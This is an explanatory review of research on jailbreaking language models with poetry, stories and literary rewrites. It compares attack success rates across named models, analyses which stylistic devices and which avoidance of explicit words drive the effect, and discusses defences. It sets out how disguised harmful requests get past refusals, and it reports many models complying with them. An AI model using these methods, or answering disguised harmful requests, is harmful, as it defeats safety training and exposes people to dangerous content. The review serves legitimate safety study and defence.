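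For the larger test, the researchers took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons that covers twelve categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a poem in a single pass, using a standard instruction to preserve the request's purpose. The instruction included five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The researchers discarded the under 1% of poems that no longer belonged to the original category of harm.

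Converting a prompt to verse can change what it requests, even if its category stays the same. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, prints the instruction for what appears to be the same conversion. The instruction is to disguise the request and to ask for practical guidance. Some of the poems may therefore differ from the original prose in substance as well as style, because they ask for more.

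The 25 models, from nine companies, answered each prompt once. Three language models then voted on whether each response was unsafe. A response counted as unsafe if it gave harmful instructions or simply went along with a harmful request. People reviewed the uncertain cases, and five annotators also labelled 600 responses, about 1% of the total. The paper describes the annotators' agreement with the three judge models as strong.

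All three judge models were also tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the poems. Bisconti and colleagues consider their success rates a lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they also note that language models tend to overcount unsafe responses, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Since the same judges scored prose and verse, the difference between the two rates is probably more reliable than either rate alone.

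### Results by model

The table shows attack success rates for some of the models. The first two columns are for the same 1,200 benchmark requests.

| Model | Prose | Converted verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.9% | 55.4% | 90% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% |
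| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Average of all 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

On average, the benchmark requests succeeded about five times as often in verse as in prose. The abstract's figure of up to 18 times comes from Qwen3-Max, which refused nearly all the prose requests. MLCommons' own jailbreak rewrites had produced a smaller increase in the rate of unsafe responses, from 20.1% to 39.9%, but that result used a different judging system.

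The researchers call the attack universal in the title because it works to some extent on every family of models, though not on every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe responses to verse than to prose, and GPT-5 nano refused all 20 hand-written poems. The effect also varied greatly by developer. Converting prompts to verse raised the success rate by 62 percentage points on DeepSeek's models and by 3 points on Anthropic's.

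The paper also reports that smaller models resist verse better than larger ones from the same company, possibly because they fail to interpret the metaphors. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern, with attack success rates on converted verse of 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5% from the largest model to the smallest. But attacks succeeded more often on the smaller of OpenAI's two open models than on the larger (23.3% against 8.9%), and the rates for the three Gemini models were within two points of each other.

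### Do people write better triggers?

The hand-written poems had a higher success rate than the model-written ones on 24 of the 25 models. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, concludes in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that people are apparently still better at writing poetry.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though there were only 20 hand-written poems. Their individual success rates ranged from 24% to 84%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. The standard error of the average is then

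17 ÷ √20 ≈ 3.8 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 70%, well above 43%. This treats the 20 poems as typical of what the researchers could write. However, the paper's results table calls them the "Top 20", so the researchers may have written more and kept the best. DeepSeek-R1 had one attempt at each poem, and nobody selected its most successful ones.

The topic of the requests probably matters more. The next table averages the study's results by topic, using the paper's matching of benchmark categories to the poems' topics.

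| Topic | Hand-written poems | Converted verse |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 53% (7 poems) | 45% |
| Manipulation | 44% (3 poems) | 40% |
| Hacking | 78% (6 poems) | 48% |
| Loss of control over AI | 68% (4 poems) | – |

The gap is only 4 to 8 points for weapons and manipulation. It is 30 points for hacking, but the benchmark has no hacking category, so the converted verse in that row covers violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property. Models may be more willing to discuss hacking, which security professionals ask about for legitimate reasons. Requests about losing control of AI also succeeded often, but the benchmark has no close match for them.

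The study reports no results for prose versions of the 20 poems, so it doesn't show how much of the 62% success rate was due to verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues later tested 20 pairs of poems and prose requests on the same four topics, possibly including the original poems. On Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions succeeded. Having a model convert the benchmark requests into verse raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-14B from 10.4% to 46.9%. The model-written poems therefore succeeded more often than the other 20, which hardly improved on prose. Twenty pairs on one model are too few to establish how much verse contributes, but they show that a success rate without a prose baseline can be misleading.

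DeepSeek-R1 also had human help, because its instruction included five of the researchers' poems. A fair comparison would give people and the model the same requests and number of attempts, and would leave those poems out of the model's instruction.

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) compared hand-made and model-written versions of the same requests, though in prose rather than verse. They put 512 harmful prompts into eleven tones, such as fearful, curious and polite, first with hand-made templates that put fixed wording around each request, and then by having GPT-4.1 rewrite each request to suit the tone. The rewrites had the higher success rate in 39 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. For example, on one dataset Llama 3.3 70B complied with 10.5% of the plain requests, 23.5% of the templated ones and 63.0% of the rewritten ones.

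A request seems to count as successful in those figures if any of the eleven tones worked. No single tone averaged more than 13.8% on that dataset, so much of the increase over plain requests comes from having eleven attempts. The templates and the rewrites had equal numbers of attempts, so comparing them is fair. But a template is the same for every request, and a person who wrote each text separately might do as well as GPT-4.1, so the result is better evidence for tailoring the text than for using a machine to write it.

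### Which features of verse matter

Verse differs from prose in many ways at once. To separate these differences, Sorokoletova and colleagues divided poetic devices into sound, vocabulary, syntax, structure (rhyme, metre and stanza form) and meaning (imagery and metaphor). They used 30 prose requests, each paired with a poem converted from it. They removed devices one at a time from poems that had succeeded on Qwen3-14B, added them one at a time to prose that had failed, and then tried combinations.

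Changing a single poetic device reversed the outcome about 16% of the time. Removing rhyme made 5 of 30 successful poems fail, and adding it made 7 of 30 failed prose requests succeed. The researchers attribute those seven successes to vocabulary, because they had replaced explicit words that tend to trigger refusals in order to find rhymes.

They then tested vocabulary directly by moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems. This consistently changed the outcomes, while substituting fairly neutral words did not. One poem still worked after losing several metrical features, and the model refused only when almost nothing poetic remained.

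The researchers conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient, and that poems succeed through an accumulation of oddities combined with the avoidance of explicit words. However, vocabulary is on their list of devices, and it is the only one they single out as having a consistent effect. Verse may work largely because it lends itself to indirect wording. The researchers give no figures for the vocabulary test, so it is hard to tell how much rhythm, line breaks and imagery add. They also don't report how often a rewording that keeps every device reverses the outcome, so some of the 16% could be due to rewording alone.

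The same study examined attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when generating a response. A simple classifier given only attention patterns could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within either format, it was only about 66% accurate at predicting whether the response was unsafe. The researchers infer that the model recognises verse, but does so largely separately from how it handles harmful content.

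The two formats should be easy to tell apart, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose and had different punctuation. The weak result for safety is harder to interpret, because the classifier used heavily averaged data and, as the researchers point out, refusal may depend on parts of the network they did not examine.

### Folktales and Portuguese verse

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) used stories instead of verse. They wrote 40 short science-fiction tales with harmful content in the plot and asked models to analyse each one using the categories of Vladimir Propp, who described Russian folktales as sequences of standard plot functions. The attack's average success rate was 71.3% across 26 models, the same 25 as before plus Gemini 3 Pro.

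It is unclear how many tales that average covers. The text gives it for the whole study, but several tables give the same figure for only the ten best-performing prompts. If it covers only those ten, the rate for all 40 would be lower.

The tales also combine a style with a task, so a model may comply because the story obscures the harmful content or because the requested analysis takes priority over safety. The study didn't test the same task in plain prose, so its results can't separate these explanations. The tales did succeed on models that had mostly resisted verse. GPT-5 complied with 10% of the hand-written poems and 43% of the tales, GPT-5 mini with 5% and 35%, and GPT-5 nano with 0% and 38%.

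*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) critiques the poetry study and proposes testing Portuguese verse, but reports no experiment. Queiroz objects that the researchers treated poetry as one thing without varying metre, rhyme or line breaks, and that language models wrote most of the poems and judged the responses. Because the poems are secret, other researchers can't easily check the work. He also says the study lacks breakdowns by model and risk category, but its published tables include both.

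The proposed experiment would vary the number of syllables per line from seven to twelve, where the stresses fall, and how neighbouring vowels merge. Queiroz suggests including Brazilian traditions such as improvised sung verse and rap. Models may have been trained on fewer safety examples in Portuguese than in English, which could make them more vulnerable, but a test would need Portuguese prose as a baseline to separate the effect of verse from that of the language. He also suspects that experimental prose like Gertrude Stein's could work better than verse, because it lacks line breaks and other obvious signs of poetry.

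### Literary rewrites on models from 2026

In April 2026, the same group published *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with newer models. DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote AILuminate requests in five non-verse styles: a science-fiction tale, bureaucratic language, a fragmented text for interpretation, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewrites about 55%. The theological debate succeeded most often, at 64.7%, and the memoir least often, at 36.8%.

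| Model | ASR on the rewrites |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

These models were evidently still vulnerable to unusual writing, although the results do not show how they would respond to poems. As with the folktales, each rewrite came with an analytical task, so style alone does not explain the increase. The judges were also instructed to label a response unsafe whenever they were uncertain, which may have raised the rates. That rule applied to the plain requests too, but a clear refusal leaves much less doubt than a long interpretation of a theological debate.

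### Why verse can work without a backdoor

Nobody trained these 25 models to treat verse as a trigger, so a defender has no planted association to find and remove. Verse alone also doesn't cause harmful output, because the harmful content comes from the request. The relevant baseline is therefore the same request in prose, not the false positive rate used for backdoors.

Bisconti and colleagues attribute the weakness to what Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt called mismatched generalisation in 2023. A model learns to understand poetry by training on a wide range of text, but its safety training uses a much narrower range, mostly direct requests in ordinary prose. It can therefore understand a harmful request written in verse but may fail to refuse it.

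Several findings support this account. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models that had learned to refuse harmful requests also refused harmless ones with similar wording, but less often the more the wording differed from the training examples. This suggests that refusal depends partly on surface wording, though the evidence is indirect because it concerns harmless prompts. The vocabulary test on Qwen3-14B also suggests this.

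The most direct support for the idea that narrow safety training is the cause comes from changing that training. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) studied models during fine-tuning on poem-style instructions, which can weaken their refusals. Adding safety examples in the same style was the only defence that fully preserved the original level of safety in all three models tested. For harmful requests that asked for an answer in Shakespearean English, it reduced the attack success rate by 50.5 points on a small Qwen model and 34 points on Llama-3.1-8B. It also protected against styles not included in the training. However, these tests did not use the poems from the 2025 poetry study.

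Another possible defence is to rewrite requests in plain prose before the model answers them. When Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite emotional requests neutrally, the attack success rate on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 63.0% to 14.0% on one dataset, close to the 10.5% for the original requests. On a second dataset, which consists of jailbreak prompts, it fell from 73.1% to 14.6%, far below the 59.6% for the originals. GPT-4.1 must therefore have removed more than the emotional tone, probably including some of the jailbreak framing.

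They did not try this on poems. A perplexity filter would probably miss a fluent poem, but a program that looks for verse should catch most poems, given how easily the attention classifier did so. Blocking all verse would frustrate people who want help with their own poems, so translating verse into prose first seems more practical. The translating model would have to state the harmful request plainly, without softening or answering it.
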